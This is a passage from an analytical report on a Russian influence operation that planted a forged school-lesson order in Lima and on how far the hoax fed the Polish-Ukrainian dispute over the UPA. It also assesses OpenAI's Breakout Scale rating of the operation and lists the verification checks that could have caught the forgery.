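Polish MEPs then took the matter to the European Parliament. In late June, one of them was pressing for a debate there on the UPA, according to Abramovych's report *УПА доходить до Брюсселя* for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. A political group or a twentieth of the members can propose adding a debate to the agenda, but the chamber has to vote for it, so a small party needs allies to secure one.

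On 1 July the Catholic conservative site PCh24.pl ran a story headlined *Nawet socjaldemokraci z Parlamentu Europejskiego krytykują Ukrainę za banderyzm* (2026) ("Even social democrats from the European Parliament criticise Ukraine for Banderism"). The word "even" shows that the site, which is unsympathetic to social democrats, thought the criticism was news because of who had made it. Three weeks later, in *The Follies of Historical Memory*, Vitvitsky (2026) accused both Polish politicians and the European Parliament of using historical grievances as political tools, to the benefit of Russian propaganda.

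Meanwhile, Ukraine was planning further commemorations. Mykyta Poturaiev, a member of parliament from Zelensky's party, told the Polish news agency PAP on 29 June that nobody had yet drawn up a list for a planned National Pantheon, but that it might include Bandera (NCZAS.INFO, *Bandera w ukraińskim Panteonie Narodowym?*, 2026). In early July, users of the Polish link-sharing site Wykop discussed a Lviv culture commission's proposal to dedicate 2027 to Roman Shukhevych, the UPA and Oleh Olzhych, a poet and OUN leader (Wykop, *#bandera*).

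The dispute escalated in September. On the 11th Grzegorz Braun, very probably the MEP who responded to the Lima story, destroyed a monument near the Ukrainian border, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, which described it as honouring accomplices of the UPA. Five days later Vesti reported a speech in the European Parliament by Marcin Sypniewski, an MEP from the far-right Confederation alliance. Sypniewski argued that Ukraine should receive no more money while it honours Bandera and Shukhevych, and tore up portraits of both men (Popov (2026), in *В Европарламенте призвали лишить Украину денег из-за героизации бандеровцев*). The report shows what Russian state media chose to broadcast, but it gives only selected lines in Russian translation. An assessor would need the Parliament's verbatim record for Sypniewski's exact words.

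On 20 October the Lviv regional council declared 2027 the year of Shukhevych and of the UPA, with 52 deputies in favour. Jastrzębski (2026) reports this in *Неудобная правда. Власти Польши пасуют перед бандеризмом на Украине*, a *Myśl Polska* article translated by the Russian state site InoSMI. He found the vote unsurprising. The council had passed a similar resolution in November 2006, making 2007 a Shukhevych year.

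### What the two sides want

Each government says its demands are reasonable and limited. Each also finds the other's demands an intrusion.

Nawrocki argues that the choice of a unit's name matters beyond Ukraine's internal affairs, as Radio Svoboda's *Навроцький позбавив Зеленського ордена через назву підрозділу на честь УПА. Сибіга відповів* reports. Not all Polish critics of Ukrainian commemoration claim that extremists have taken over Ukraine. Pieczyński (2026), in *Czciciel Bandery i Szuchewycza*, describes Lviv's mayor, Andrii Sadovyi, as a pro-European liberal who wants to work with Poland, but objects that he still honours people whom Pieczyński regards as perpetrators of genocide. This objection is harder for Kyiv to answer than the Russian charge that Nazis run Ukraine, because it is partly true, in that mainstream Ukrainian politicians do honour these men.

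Ukrainian politicians say that a state chooses its own heroes, as Poland does. Poturaiev told PAP that the people who drafted the Pantheon plan had studied Poland's experience and borrowed from it. He also presented Bandera as having proclaimed a Ukrainian state in 1941, though Bandera's deputy read out the proclamation. Łukasz Adamski, who directs a Polish centre for dialogue with the countries to the east, doubts that Polish feelings have much influence on Kyiv's decisions. When Ukraine unveiled a monument to Ivan Mazepa, a Cossack leader who turned against the Russian tsar in 1708, some wondered whether it was meant to calm the row. Adamski thought Kyiv was simply carrying out its own vision of history, according to dzieje.pl's *Eksperci*.

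Polish officials treat exhumation as a humanitarian matter that should not depend on anything else. Ukraine accepts the principle but has asked for reciprocity, especially the restoration of a plaque with the names of UPA fighters on their grave at Monastyrz, in south-eastern Poland. Poland repaired the grave in 2020 without the names. Before 2026, the two sides had made more progress on exhumation than on any other disputed question.

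Polish politicians have more power over Ukraine's accession to the EU, since every member state must agree to it. In 2024 the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Ukraine would not join until it had settled the question of Volhynia, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, made a similar point about historical standards. Both men's parties supported Ukraine's war effort, so the condition was not confined to the far right. Ukrainian officials tend to reply that membership depends on laws, institutions and the economy, and that Poland would be safer with Ukraine in the EU. Vitvitsky makes a similar argument, that the two countries share vital security interests and the quarrel is too dangerous to continue.

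### Polish opinion of Ukrainians

Polish attitudes toward Ukrainians had also been worsening for some time. In an annual survey of attitudes toward other nations by CBOS, Poland's publicly funded polling institute, the share of people who said they liked Ukrainians fell from 51% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 30% in early 2025, when 38% said they disliked them. Support for taking in Ukrainian refugees fell from 94% in March 2022 to about half in 2025.

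The war's first year had produced unusual warmth between Poles and Ukrainians, and some decline was likely regardless. They also quarrelled over grain imports, refugee benefits and access to doctors and schools, which have nothing to do with Bandera. The polls don't show how much of the fall each of these caused. But the 21-point drop over two years came entirely before the hoax, so any decline in a later survey would be hard to attribute to the hoax. A survey from the autumn of 2026 would also reflect reactions to the revoked honour, the Pantheon and the destroyed monument, and no pollster could isolate the effect of a story about one school in Peru.

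### Which events the Lima story could have influenced

The first known Peruvian report of the school events dates from 26 June and the first known Polish one from 2 July. Polish and Ukrainian politicians cannot have been responding to press coverage of the events before 26 June. To know of the events before 2 July, they would have had to read the Lima newspapers or find the posts on X.

| Date | Event | Could the Lima story have influenced it? |
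|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | Remembrance day; proposed ban on Bandera's symbols; attacks on Ukrainian sites | No |
| 26 May 2026 | Zelensky names the unit after the UPA | No; a month before any known coverage |
| 19 June | Nawrocki revokes Zelensky's honour | No; a week before any known coverage |
| 21 June | Zelensky refuses to withdraw the name | No |
| Late June | A Polish MEP seeks a debate on the UPA | Very unlikely; no known Polish coverage yet |
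| 29 June | Poturaiev says the Pantheon may include Bandera | Very unlikely |
| Early July | A Lviv commission proposes a UPA year | Possible in principle; no sign of it |
| 11 September | Braun destroys a monument | Possible in principle; no sign of it |
| 16 September | Sypniewski tears up the portraits | Possible; Vesti's account has no mention of Peru |
| 20 October | The Lviv council declares the UPA year | Possible in principle; the hoax was public by then |

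The decisions that turned an old grievance into a crisis between two presidents are all in the first part of the table. Two of the later events were decisions in Lviv, and it seems unlikely that a lesson in Peru led a Ukrainian council to honour Shukhevych.

Braun and Sypniewski both had ample reason to act without the hoax. In 2025 Braun took down a Ukrainian flag from the town hall in Biała Podlaska during his presidential campaign, in which he won more than 6% of the vote. Sypniewski belongs to a rival party that Braun left that year, and the two compete for many of the same voters. According to Vesti, Sypniewski's speech was about monuments in Ukraine and the victims of the massacres. A speech about Kyiv's cult of Bandera would have been a natural place to use the Lima story if it had impressed him.

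*Myśl Polska* provides a better test. It had published Piskorski's piece accusing Ukrainian diplomats of promoting Bandera at a school in San Borja, Peru. Less than four months later, it published Jastrzębski's article, much of which is a catalogue of Ukrainian offences. He lists about twenty towns that have made Bandera an honorary citizen, and mentions streets, monuments, museums, festivals and children who sing about Bandera in school, but he doesn't mention Peru.

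He may have left it out because OpenAI had exposed the hoax eighteen days earlier, so the omission does not prove that the story had been forgotten before October. The magazine could nevertheless make its case against Ukraine without the story.

### How much coverage it received

The White Eagle decision was international news. A Canadian newspaper ran Ciobanu's Associated Press report, and the American outlet ABC News carried the story in *Polish president strips Zelenskyy of honor over naming army unit* (2026). In Poland, a Catholic weekly, a conservative television channel and the national news agency all covered the dispute over the UPA within about a month. The known Peruvian coverage of the Lima events consists of La Razón's article and a report in Extra, which NPR links to. The known Polish coverage consists of Piskorski's article and other stories that OpenAI mentions but the published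 summaries don't name.

This compares types of outlet rather than counting articles, so it could have missed a large Polish portal that ran the Lima story in July. But the difference in scale is too large for a few more articles to change. A Pole with no interest in politics would probably have heard in June that the president had taken back Zelensky's medal, but would have had to read the nationalist press, or follow someone who did, to hear about San Borja.

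Russian state media also had plenty of true stories to use. Below its report on Sypniewski's speech, Vesti linked to eight earlier items about the quarrel, dated from 21 June to 11 September, including reports on the torn UPA flag in the European Parliament, Kyiv's anger over the monument and the Polish foreign ministry's warning about the Pantheon. Peru appears in none of the eight headlines. An editor in Moscow could show Poles and Ukrainians at odds every few days without using a fake, though he might also have had reason to keep a state broadcaster away from a covert operation's work.

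### Whether the operators were aiming at Poland

OpenAI's disclosure points mainly to another target, Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, which Antoniuk says the operation chiefly aimed to damage. Dubrovsky's article for RFE/RL's Russian service, *"Темная Кларк" Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, likewise describes an effort to set Ukraine and Latin America against each other.

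The date of the emails also suggests that the operators did not plan to exploit the row over the military unit. BlackSeaNews dates the emails to 21 May, five days before Zelensky's decree, and that date fits the forgers' pretext of a cultural diversity day. Unless somebody in Moscow knew of the decree in advance, the operators were lucky in their timing, because they could not have known that the UPA would dominate Polish politics a month later.

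The choice of portraits also suggests that the exhibition was a Russian's idea of what would shock, put together for a public that might be told these men were fascists. Bandera offends Poles more than almost anyone else from Ukrainian history, but many Poles who know of Symon Petliura remember him as an ally. In 1920 his troops marched on Kyiv alongside those of Józef Piłsudski, the Polish head of state. Someone designing a display to anger Poles would have hung up Shukhevych, who led the UPA, instead of Petliura. Pairing Petliura with Bandera makes more sense for a Russian designer, because Soviet and Russian propagandists have used the two names for generations to stand for Ukrainian nationalism.

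The operators' claim to have placed the Polish stories counts against this, as does La Razón's reference to Volhynia, a reference that had no obvious purpose in Lima. If the claim is true, the operators had Poland in mind by the end of June, when the dispute had made it an attractive market. They most likely planned the hoax for Latin America and then tried to use it in Poland, or at least took credit when someone else used it there.

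Attempts that were certainly aimed at Poles look different. In August 2025 Polish security services detained a 17-year-old Ukrainian whom they accused of working for a foreign intelligence service. The acts he was suspected of included painting the UPA's colours and a slogan praising it on the memorial to the Volhynia victims at Domostawa, in south-eastern Poland. Polish officials treated the case as part of Russia's sabotage campaign. Whoever ordered the vandalism chose a place that Poles care about, days after the flag at the Warsaw concert had put the UPA in the news. The message could reach Poles without translation or coverage in a newspaper on another continent. Without a suspect, most people would have assumed that a Ukrainian nationalist was responsible.

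A Belarusian activist, Alexander Usovsky, had earlier tried to exploit the same history. Emails that Ukrainian hackers published in 2017 showed that he had sought Russian money for Polish nationalist groups and their protests against Ukraine in the years after 2014. He looked for Poles whose anger was already real and offered to pay their expenses, rather than inventing an outrage to provoke them.

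Other Russian operators have written to Poles in Polish. OpenAI (2024) banned four clusters of accounts linked to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that targeted Europe and North America. One cluster produced short comments in five languages, including Polish. Neither Bot Mutiny nor NPR describes anything Dark Clark's operators wrote in Polish.

The Lima school hoax was a more roundabout way to reach Poles than the Domostawa vandalism, and it depended on strangers at every stage. Its one advantage was that its accusation was against the Ukrainian state, whereas the vandalism could only suggest that some Ukrainians in Poland admired the UPA.

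### What the hoax added

The hoax added material to the dispute. It led to at least one Polish article, and OpenAI found others. After the *Myśl Polska* article, an MEP responded by suggesting a ban on the entry of people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR.

This is not a concern, because Poland had already been doing something like the proposal for nine years. In November 2017, under a Law and Justice government, Polish border guards turned back Sviatoslav Sheremet, a Ukrainian official responsible for commemorations, after the foreign minister had promised to keep out people with extreme anti-Polish views. Writing in October 2026, Jastrzębski names Sheremet as the one Lviv deputy barred from Poland and complains that the other 51 who voted for the UPA year can still visit. The demand for wider bans therefore also appeared in the same magazine after the hoax, with a real vote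 in Lviv to justify it.

The Lima story added only one new claim, that Ukraine's diplomats were teaching foreign children to admire Bandera. Polish critics could already point to streets, statues and a military unit, but all of those were in Ukraine. An embassy campaign abroad would have been more aggressive and given other governments a reason to object. Marcin Jędrysiak, of the Warsaw think tank OSW, had separately suggested that Ukraine might try to promote its view of the past in the West, so Polish readers had some reason to find the story plausible.

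The idea does not seem to have lasted. A campaign against Kyiv's cultural diplomacy would have led to later demands, such as calls to investigate Ukrainian embassies or to warn Latin American governments, but neither Vesti's account of Sypniewski's speech nor Jastrzębski's article includes any. OpenAI's phrase "fed into" is therefore accurate only in the sense that the hoax added a little to a much larger dispute.

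### Whether it changed the dispute

The decree, the revoked honour and the push for a debate in the European Parliament would almost certainly have come about even if the schools in Lima had deleted the emails. The Pantheon and the UPA year were Ukrainian plans with Ukrainian supporters.

Without the hoax, the dispute would have lacked a handful of articles, one MEP's remark and perhaps some angry posts underneath them. Others would have taken their place, since Piskorski had the unit, the Pantheon and the approaching anniversary of the massacres to write about that week, and Braun easily found occasions to attack Ukraine. The hoax made a larger difference in Peru, where without it the Ukrainian embassy would have been spared an inquiry and the education ministry a warning.

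One reasonable objection to this way of counting is that influence operations may work by accumulation, with individually trivial items adding up to a significant effect. Someone who sees a hundred stories about Ukrainians and Bandera may well end up disliking Ukrainians even if no single story persuaded him, and an assessor who tested the stories one at a time would find no effect. This somewhat weakens any claim that Russian propaganda as a whole has had no effect in Poland, but it applies much less to the Lima school hoax. In the summer of 2026, most such stories were true and the biggest came from two presidents, so removing the hoax would have barely reduced the total.

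The hoax might still have had effects that news coverage missed. A diplomat could have raised it privately with a Ukrainian colleague, or a Polish official could have put it in a briefing before anyone knew it was false. Either would count as a small effect on government, but only if it happened between 2 July and the Peruvian ministry's warning later that month, or among people who didn't see the warning. The foreign ministries in Warsaw and Kyiv could check their files for such cases. Public effects are easier to check, since a search of Polish members' speeches in the European Parliament from July to October for the words "Peru" and "Lima" would show whether the story came up in the chamber.

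## Rating the operation's political reach

OpenAI rated Dark Clark at Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from operations that stay on one platform up to those that affect public policy. The rating concerns how far the operators' material spread. Material can spread widely without changing anyone's mind, so the operation could rate highly even though its Lima school hoax barely affected the Polish-Ukrainian dispute. Ben Nimmo, a British researcher, published the scale in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and has worked on its reports about influence operations.

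### How the Breakout Scale works

Nimmo explained the scale again, with more examples, in his chapter of a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). To place an operation on the scale, an investigator asks how many platforms carry its material and how many communities see it. A platform can be a social network, a newspaper, a celebrity's public statements or occasionally a street event. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from the same source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

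| Category | What the operation's material has reached | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| 2 | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them |
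| 3 | Several communities on each of several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in four places began sharing its posts in late 2020 |
| 4 | Mainstream media, which report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician with a large following, who amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
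| 6 | Real-world events, law, policy or diplomacy, where it has a direct effect or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by Indian Chronicles, a fifteen-year operation |

Nimmo ranks politicians above newspapers because a candidate who repeats a false story will probably make many outlets cover it at once. He puts musicians and actors in the same category as politicians because they can spread a story to people who never follow the news.

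*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) describes the 2020 Brookings version of the top category as covering a policy response or a call to violence. By 2022 Nimmo had widened it to include any direct real-world effect, or a credible risk of one. Calling two hostile groups to protest at the same time and place qualifies, but a vague threat does not.

OpenAI still credits Brookings for the scale but describes it more loosely than Nimmo does. It has presented the scale as a measure of "impact" since at least May 2024, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. Nimmo wrote "potential impact" and said he chose the phrase deliberately, because measuring an operation's effect on a society would take later analysis of much more data. In the press, Johnson went further and wrote that OpenAI rated the two operations it disclosed in October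 "for severity". Readers who see that Dark Clark scored 5 out of 6 for severity will probably imagine serious damage, which the scale was never meant to measure.

### What "first" covers

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted and reported, as Lautman notes, but other investigators had found such operations years earlier. In the Secondary Infektion case, Corbyn presented the leaked trade documents in 2019, a few weeks before a general election. Venezuela's foreign minister later shared a Spamouflage video about the pandemic with his 1.7 million followers. Secondary Infektion was Russian, so Dark Clark was not the first Russian operation to reach Category 5.

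Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and these are OpenAI's comparison group. The group excludes operators who used another company's chatbot or none, and any OpenAI did not catch. Most of the operations reached very few people. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the five in the May 2024 report rated above Category 2, and Johnson writes that few have done so since.

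OpenAI may also have had an unusually good view of Dark Clark's successes. The operators wrote reports listing their achievements, and NPR says OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns mentioned in the accounts. OpenAI therefore had a list of leads, including one to a Polish politician. Operators who only generate comments leave no such list, so OpenAI could easily have missed a politician repeating one of those comments. Some earlier operations may therefore have deserved a higher rating than they received.

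### The reactions behind the rating

The MEP's response seems to have mattered most to the rating. NPR reports that OpenAI considered the Lima campaign the widest-reaching it had seen because it led to a public response from a political figure. His response is clearly linked to the Polish stories, but the operators' role in getting those stories published is less certain.

OpenAI also cited official denials and fact-checks from Latin America. Johnson says only that these "appear" to respond to Dark Clark's material, and the evidence that they do is stronger for some than for others.

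The Bolivian government's denial has the strongest connection to the operation. It followed a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz. Johnson says the operators released the recording, and Antoniuk confirms that they used ChatGPT to write scripts for recordings of this kind. If OpenAI found the script for this one in a banned account, the link is close to certain, but none of the press reports covers whether it did.

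One of the official responses Johnson links to is a statement that Gilda Alcívar, an Ecuadorian minister, posted on X on 16 June 2026. It is probably the education minister's condemnation of the school ceremonies of allegiance to President Noboa. A member of Noboa's government had reason to condemn such ceremonies whoever was behind them, so her statement is not evidence of who forged the instructions.

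Lupa Media's fact-check has the weakest connection because it does not identify who made the TikTok video about recruiting Ecuadorians to fight for Ukraine.

Johnson suggests that fact-checks and denials tend to come when a story has grown so big that the authorities must respond. That is often true, but the Bolivian case may be an exception. A rumour during anti-government protests that the capital is about to lose its water could cause panic even if only a few thousand people have heard it, so a sensible government would deny it early. The denial is therefore good evidence that officials thought the rumour was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it had spread widely.

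Politicians or officials in three countries reacted to material that probably came from Dark Clark. In the published accounts, only the Polish politician treated it as true.

### The Lima school hoax by itself

Nimmo recommends rating a long operation moment by moment, and the Lima school hoax is easy to follow this way. The categories below are this report's own, based on his 2022 definitions, because OpenAI published only an overall rating.

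| Stage of the hoax | Category reached |
|---|---|
| Forged emails to schools | None; the public had seen nothing |
| Posts on X about the event | 1, or 2 if several communities saw them |
| Reports in La Razón and Extra | 4 |
| The article in *Myśl Polska* | Still 4 |
| The MEP's response | 5 |

A single newspaper article took the operation from the posts to Category 4. La Razón reported the event without questioning who had organised it, which is what Nimmo means by uncritical coverage. He adds that a report counts if it brings a claim to a new audience, even if it doesn't endorse the claim. La Razón's friendly tone toward Ukraine therefore doesn't affect the rating.

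Without the MEP, the hoax would reach only Category 4. The operation as a whole might still deserve a 5, depending on whether Alcívar and the Bolivian government count as having amplified its material. Nimmo's definition requires a prominent person to "amplify" the material. A minister who condemns a forgery tells more people about it, but few people would call that amplification. If OpenAI reserves Category 5 for people who pass a story on as true, Dark Clark's rating depends entirely on the Polish MEP.

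The operation arguably also fits Category 6. Nimmo's chapter in Jackson and colleagues gives the example of a member of a parliament who responds to a false story by calling for an organisation to be banned or defunded. The MEP's suggested entry ban on Bandera's supporters is very close to that example, although it would apply to individuals rather than an organisation.

OpenAI's lower rating still seems right. Nimmo's example requires the politician to make the demand because of the false story, and the Polish far right had plenty of other reasons to want Bandera's admirers kept out. No government is known to have acted on the idea.

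The Ukrainian embassy's inquiry and the Peruvian education ministry's warning raise a similar problem. Both were real government actions caused by the hoax, so on a literal reading they would count as effects on diplomacy and policy. But they also exposed the fraud. If they were enough for Category 6, almost any forgery that a ministry investigated would reach the top of the scale.

There is no sign that any government acted on the story as though it were true, which a clear Category 6 rating would have required. Poland's foreign ministry could have summoned the Ukrainian ambassador over the lesson in San Borja, much as Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador, or border guards could have turned someone away under a rule that the story had helped to justify. A European Parliament resolution that cited the event would probably have qualified too, but there is no sign of one.

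Even the rating of 5 looks too high if we consider only the hoax's audience in Poland. Nimmo puts partisan Facebook pages with thousands of followers in Category 1 when the followers already believe the message, because the pages win no new converts. Many readers of *Myśl Polska* and supporters of the MEP (very probably Grzegorz Braun) must have disliked Ukraine's treatment of Bandera long before they heard about the school in Lima. Nimmo ranked politicians above newspapers because they set off a wave of coverage, and nobody has found such a wave here.

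### Dark Clark and other operations

On the day it disclosed Dark Clark, OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines, its name for the Iranian operation that pitched articles under false names. It gave the articles a 4 and the operation's social media comments a 2. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News counted at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor alone, according to NPR.

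Bogus Bylines published far more material than the handful of known stories about the Lima event. It probably reached more readers too, though many of its articles drew few comments or reactions. It still rates lower, presumably because OpenAI found no prominent person who had spread its articles. The difference between a 4 and a 5 reflects who spread the material and does not mean that more people saw Dark Clark's.

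OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put the International Burke Institute campaign, which also came from Russia, at the lower end of Category 3. The campaign's social media posts typically got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One of its operators made logos for about a dozen channels that focused on five countries, including Poland. The campaign may therefore have tried to reach Poles more directly than Dark Clark did, but it rated two categories lower.

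In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, the former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls the Institute's reach modest and finds its infrastructure more notable. OpenAI made much the same judgement. An operation with a convincing institute, a list of experts and a research archive could do more harm next year than one that has just fooled a newspaper, but its rating on the Breakout Scale does not reflect this.

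The same gap affects Dark Clark's rating. *Towards A New Toolkit* argues that the scale suits operations that depend on going viral and works less well for others. The Social Research Center may well be one of those others. If the operators wanted contacts among Latin American experts, or a respectable name to use later, wide attention would have been of little use to them and might have exposed them. The Category 5 rating is based on a forged email and its consequences, and perhaps on the fake recordings, so it hardly reflects the Center, the most elaborate part of the operation.

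Operators had also used AI before to get articles into the Latin American press. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that wrote long articles in Spanish that news sites in the region published. The politician's response distinguished Dark Clark from OpenAI's other cases.

OpenAI sorted 30 operations by the channel they used and the category they reached, and found that operations that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The finding is plausible, but the scale partly guarantees it. An operation that gets an uncritical report into a mainstream newspaper is in Category 4 by definition, even if hardly anyone reads the report, while one that stays on social media cannot rise above Category 3 unless a famous person or an official reacts. The same pattern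 would appear even if fake accounts and newspapers had reached equally large audiences.

Bogus Bylines provides better evidence for the lesson because the same operators both posted comments and placed articles. OpenAI found few likes, views or replies on the comments, while some of the outlets that published the articles had substantial audiences. This comparison does not depend on how Nimmo defined the categories, but it covers only one operation, and an outlet's follower count does not show how many people read an article.

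### Objections to the rating

Critics object that measures like this one record visibility but not influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that rigorously assessing digital influence requires comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. By that standard, the Category 5 rating is not evidence of any political effect in Poland. An assessor would have to show that some voters, editors or officials acted differently because of the Lima story.

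Nimmo would accept most of this. He designed the scale for investigators who have to decide which operations need urgent attention while those operations are still running. At that stage nobody can measure changes in behaviour, but investigators can see whether a newspaper or a politician has picked up an operation's material. He also points out that an operation cannot influence people who never see its material. A Category 1 rating is therefore good evidence that an operation has failed so far, while a Category 5 rating shows only that it had a chance to succeed.

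The scale's treatment of denials is harder to defend. If the Bolivian government's statement had persuaded everyone in La Paz that the recording was fake, the operation would have failed, yet the denial could have helped to raise its rating. The MEP's response could have raised it in the same way, although he took the story further and added a demand of his own. A denial does introduce the claim to people who had not heard it, and some of them will remember the claim better than the correction. During an operation, an investigator often cannot tell whether a denial will do more to spread the claim or to discredit it. But OpenAI published its rating months after the events, when it could have distinguished the people who believed the material from those who rejected it.

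A single politician can also change the rating too easily. Nimmo's definition refers to people with "a major following" but gives no number. Braun, a party leader and former presidential candidate, would meet almost any reasonable threshold in Poland, but the same remark from an MEP whom few Poles could name might have produced the same rating. Even Braun's response was much less significant than Corbyn's use of the leaked documents while campaigning to become prime minister, though both belong in Category 5.

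It still matters when a politician takes up a false story, even an obscure politician, because he can question ministers, propose amendments or ask for an official inquiry, unlike a newspaper columnist. If an investigator has time to examine only one of two operations, the one that has reached a member of a parliament is usually the better choice. Problems arise when people treat a rating meant for setting priorities as a final verdict. Nimmo's advice about long campaigns would help here. He describes Spamouflage as consistently in Category 2, with occasional breakthroughs to Category 5. OpenAI could have described Dark Clark in the same way, with one clear Category 5 moment and perhaps two doubtful ones.

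OpenAI chose the cases, graded them and announced the results. It has some interest in showing that it catches important operations, and it employs the person who invented the scale. However, its record offers little evidence that it inflates its ratings. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese-linked operators who had attacked the company itself, in part through accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. It had an obvious motive to present them as a serious threat, but said it had found no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond their own activity.

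Brandt argues that AI companies should publish regular reports because they notice activity that governments and social media platforms may miss. In this case, nobody outside OpenAI could have read the operators' messages to their superior. Outsiders can check the published articles, but to check the rating fully they would also need the text of the MEP's response and a list of the other Polish stories. To check the claim that Dark Clark was the first of its kind, they would need to know how thoroughly OpenAI had looked for politicians' reactions to the other 29 operations.

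## Responding to a planted story before and after exposure

Peruvian education officials issued the first official correction of the Lima school hoax almost three months before OpenAI's disclosure. On 17 July 2026 Marcos Tupayachi, the regional director of education for metropolitan Lima, told the city's seven district offices that an order issued in his name was false. Three days later one of those offices, UGEL 06, passed the warning to its schools in *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026) and attached the forged order.

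The forged order, dated 12 May, required state schools to hold the lesson on 21 May. By 9 p.m. that day, they were to send at least seven photographs, a video and a written report to a Gmail address with the education authority's web domain before the @ sign. The forgers promised a grant of US$15,000 to the three best schools.

The order also helps explain how the Ukrainian embassy came into the story. The forgers twice cited coordination with the embassy, so the people who credited it on X may have repeated what teachers had read. But the text of the order doesn't mention the Volhynia massacres. La Razón's claim that the embassy had supplied materials on them must have come either from the annex of teaching materials, whose title mentions only the three portraits, or from another source.

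Officials exposed the forgery by looking up the file number printed on it, which belonged to a private citizen's request for an official electronic mailbox. The embassy had also told them it had no part in the event and had sent no documents. UGEL 06 does not say how many schools complied, and does not mention Russia or the press. Its notice was for head teachers, so few readers of La Razón or *Myśl Polska* are likely to have seen it.

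### Reactions after 8 October

According to Bot Mutiny, which does not name the relevant authorities, OpenAI gave them information about Dark Clark. It is not known what they did with it. No public comment on the disclosure has been found from Grzegorz Braun (very probably the MEP in question), *Myśl Polska*, La Razón, the Polish and Ukrainian foreign ministries, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation or the EU institutions. The Peruvian education authorities are known to have spoken only in July. This is weak evidence that they all kept silent, since a social media post or an answer at a press briefing would be easy to miss.

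Polish and Ukrainian specialists do comment on other operations. In July 2026 experts from NASK, a Polish state cybersecurity research institute, and from the Ukrainian centre warned about AI-generated videos that had spread widely on social media, in which fake Polish soldiers criticised Ukraine, the EU and the Polish government (OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026)). If the two bodies did ignore the Lima story, they may have decided that a warning would bring it more readers than it already had.

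The clearest Polish response came from outside government. On 22 October, Disinfo Digest published its analysis, calling the affair a Russian provocation in the headline.

Exposure can also lead to a dispute over the facts. When OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute in August, the institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank, Fortune (2026) reports. It argued that other people's use of its publications did not prove coordination or funding. *Myśl Polska* could make the same argument on stronger grounds, because nobody has shown that its writer dealt with the operators.

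### Checks that would have caught the false claims

The story was harder than usual to verify because much of it was probably true. At least one school seems to have held the lesson and put up the portraits. The false claims concerned who had ordered the lesson and why. A reporter who called the school and asked only whether the event had happened would probably have heard that it had, and might then have published the rest of the story with more confidence.

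| Check | Who could have made it | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the order with the education authority | Head teachers, then reporters | The forged instruction | Who forged it |
| Ask the Ukrainian embassy | La Razón, *Myśl Polska*, the MEP's staff | The claim that the embassy was behind the lesson | The forgery, unless the embassy made its own inquiries |
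| Trace the photograph | La Razón | A supplier with no connection to the school | Any falsehood in the picture, which was probably genuine |
| Ask why anyone was offering the story to Polish newsrooms | Polish editors | An operator or go-between behind the pitch | Everything, if the writer found the story himself |

Only the first check could have prevented the lesson. A head teacher could have made it without access to the ministry's records, because the Gmail address was suspicious enough to justify a call to the regional office. Officials in Poland have dealt with this kind of impersonation before. In March 2025, during the presidential campaign, someone posing as Ukrainian House, a large Ukrainian organisation in Poland, wrote to the city of Bydgoszcz and asked it to organise a rally for the liberal candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski. According to Odessa Journal's *Fake letters and "friends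 of Ukrainians"*, the sender used an address very similar to the real one and wrote to at least four other cities.

For journalists, the most useful call was to the Ukrainian embassy. The Polish article depended on the accusation that the embassy had a part in the lesson, and the embassy would have denied it. An editor who distrusted Ukrainian diplomats could then have asked the school to show him its instructions. These would have led him to the education authority, which had no stake in a quarrel between Warsaw and Kyiv.

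Tracing the photograph means asking who took it, when, and how it reached the newsroom. If teachers took it at a real event, checking it for AI editing would not have helped. The date might have been more revealing. If the school in San Borja followed the order, its lesson was already five weeks old when La Razón reported it, and an editor could reasonably have asked why someone was promoting it then. The photograph might still have come from an innocent source, because the forgers also encouraged schools to post about the event on their own social media pages, and a newspaper could have taken it from there without any contact with the operators.

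The fourth check matters only if the operators' doubtful claim that they placed the Polish stories is true. If they or an intermediary pitched the story, a Polish editor had good reason to wonder why a stranger was sending him news of a fifteen-minute school lesson in Peru. He could have asked how the sender had heard about the lesson and whether anyone was paying for the work.

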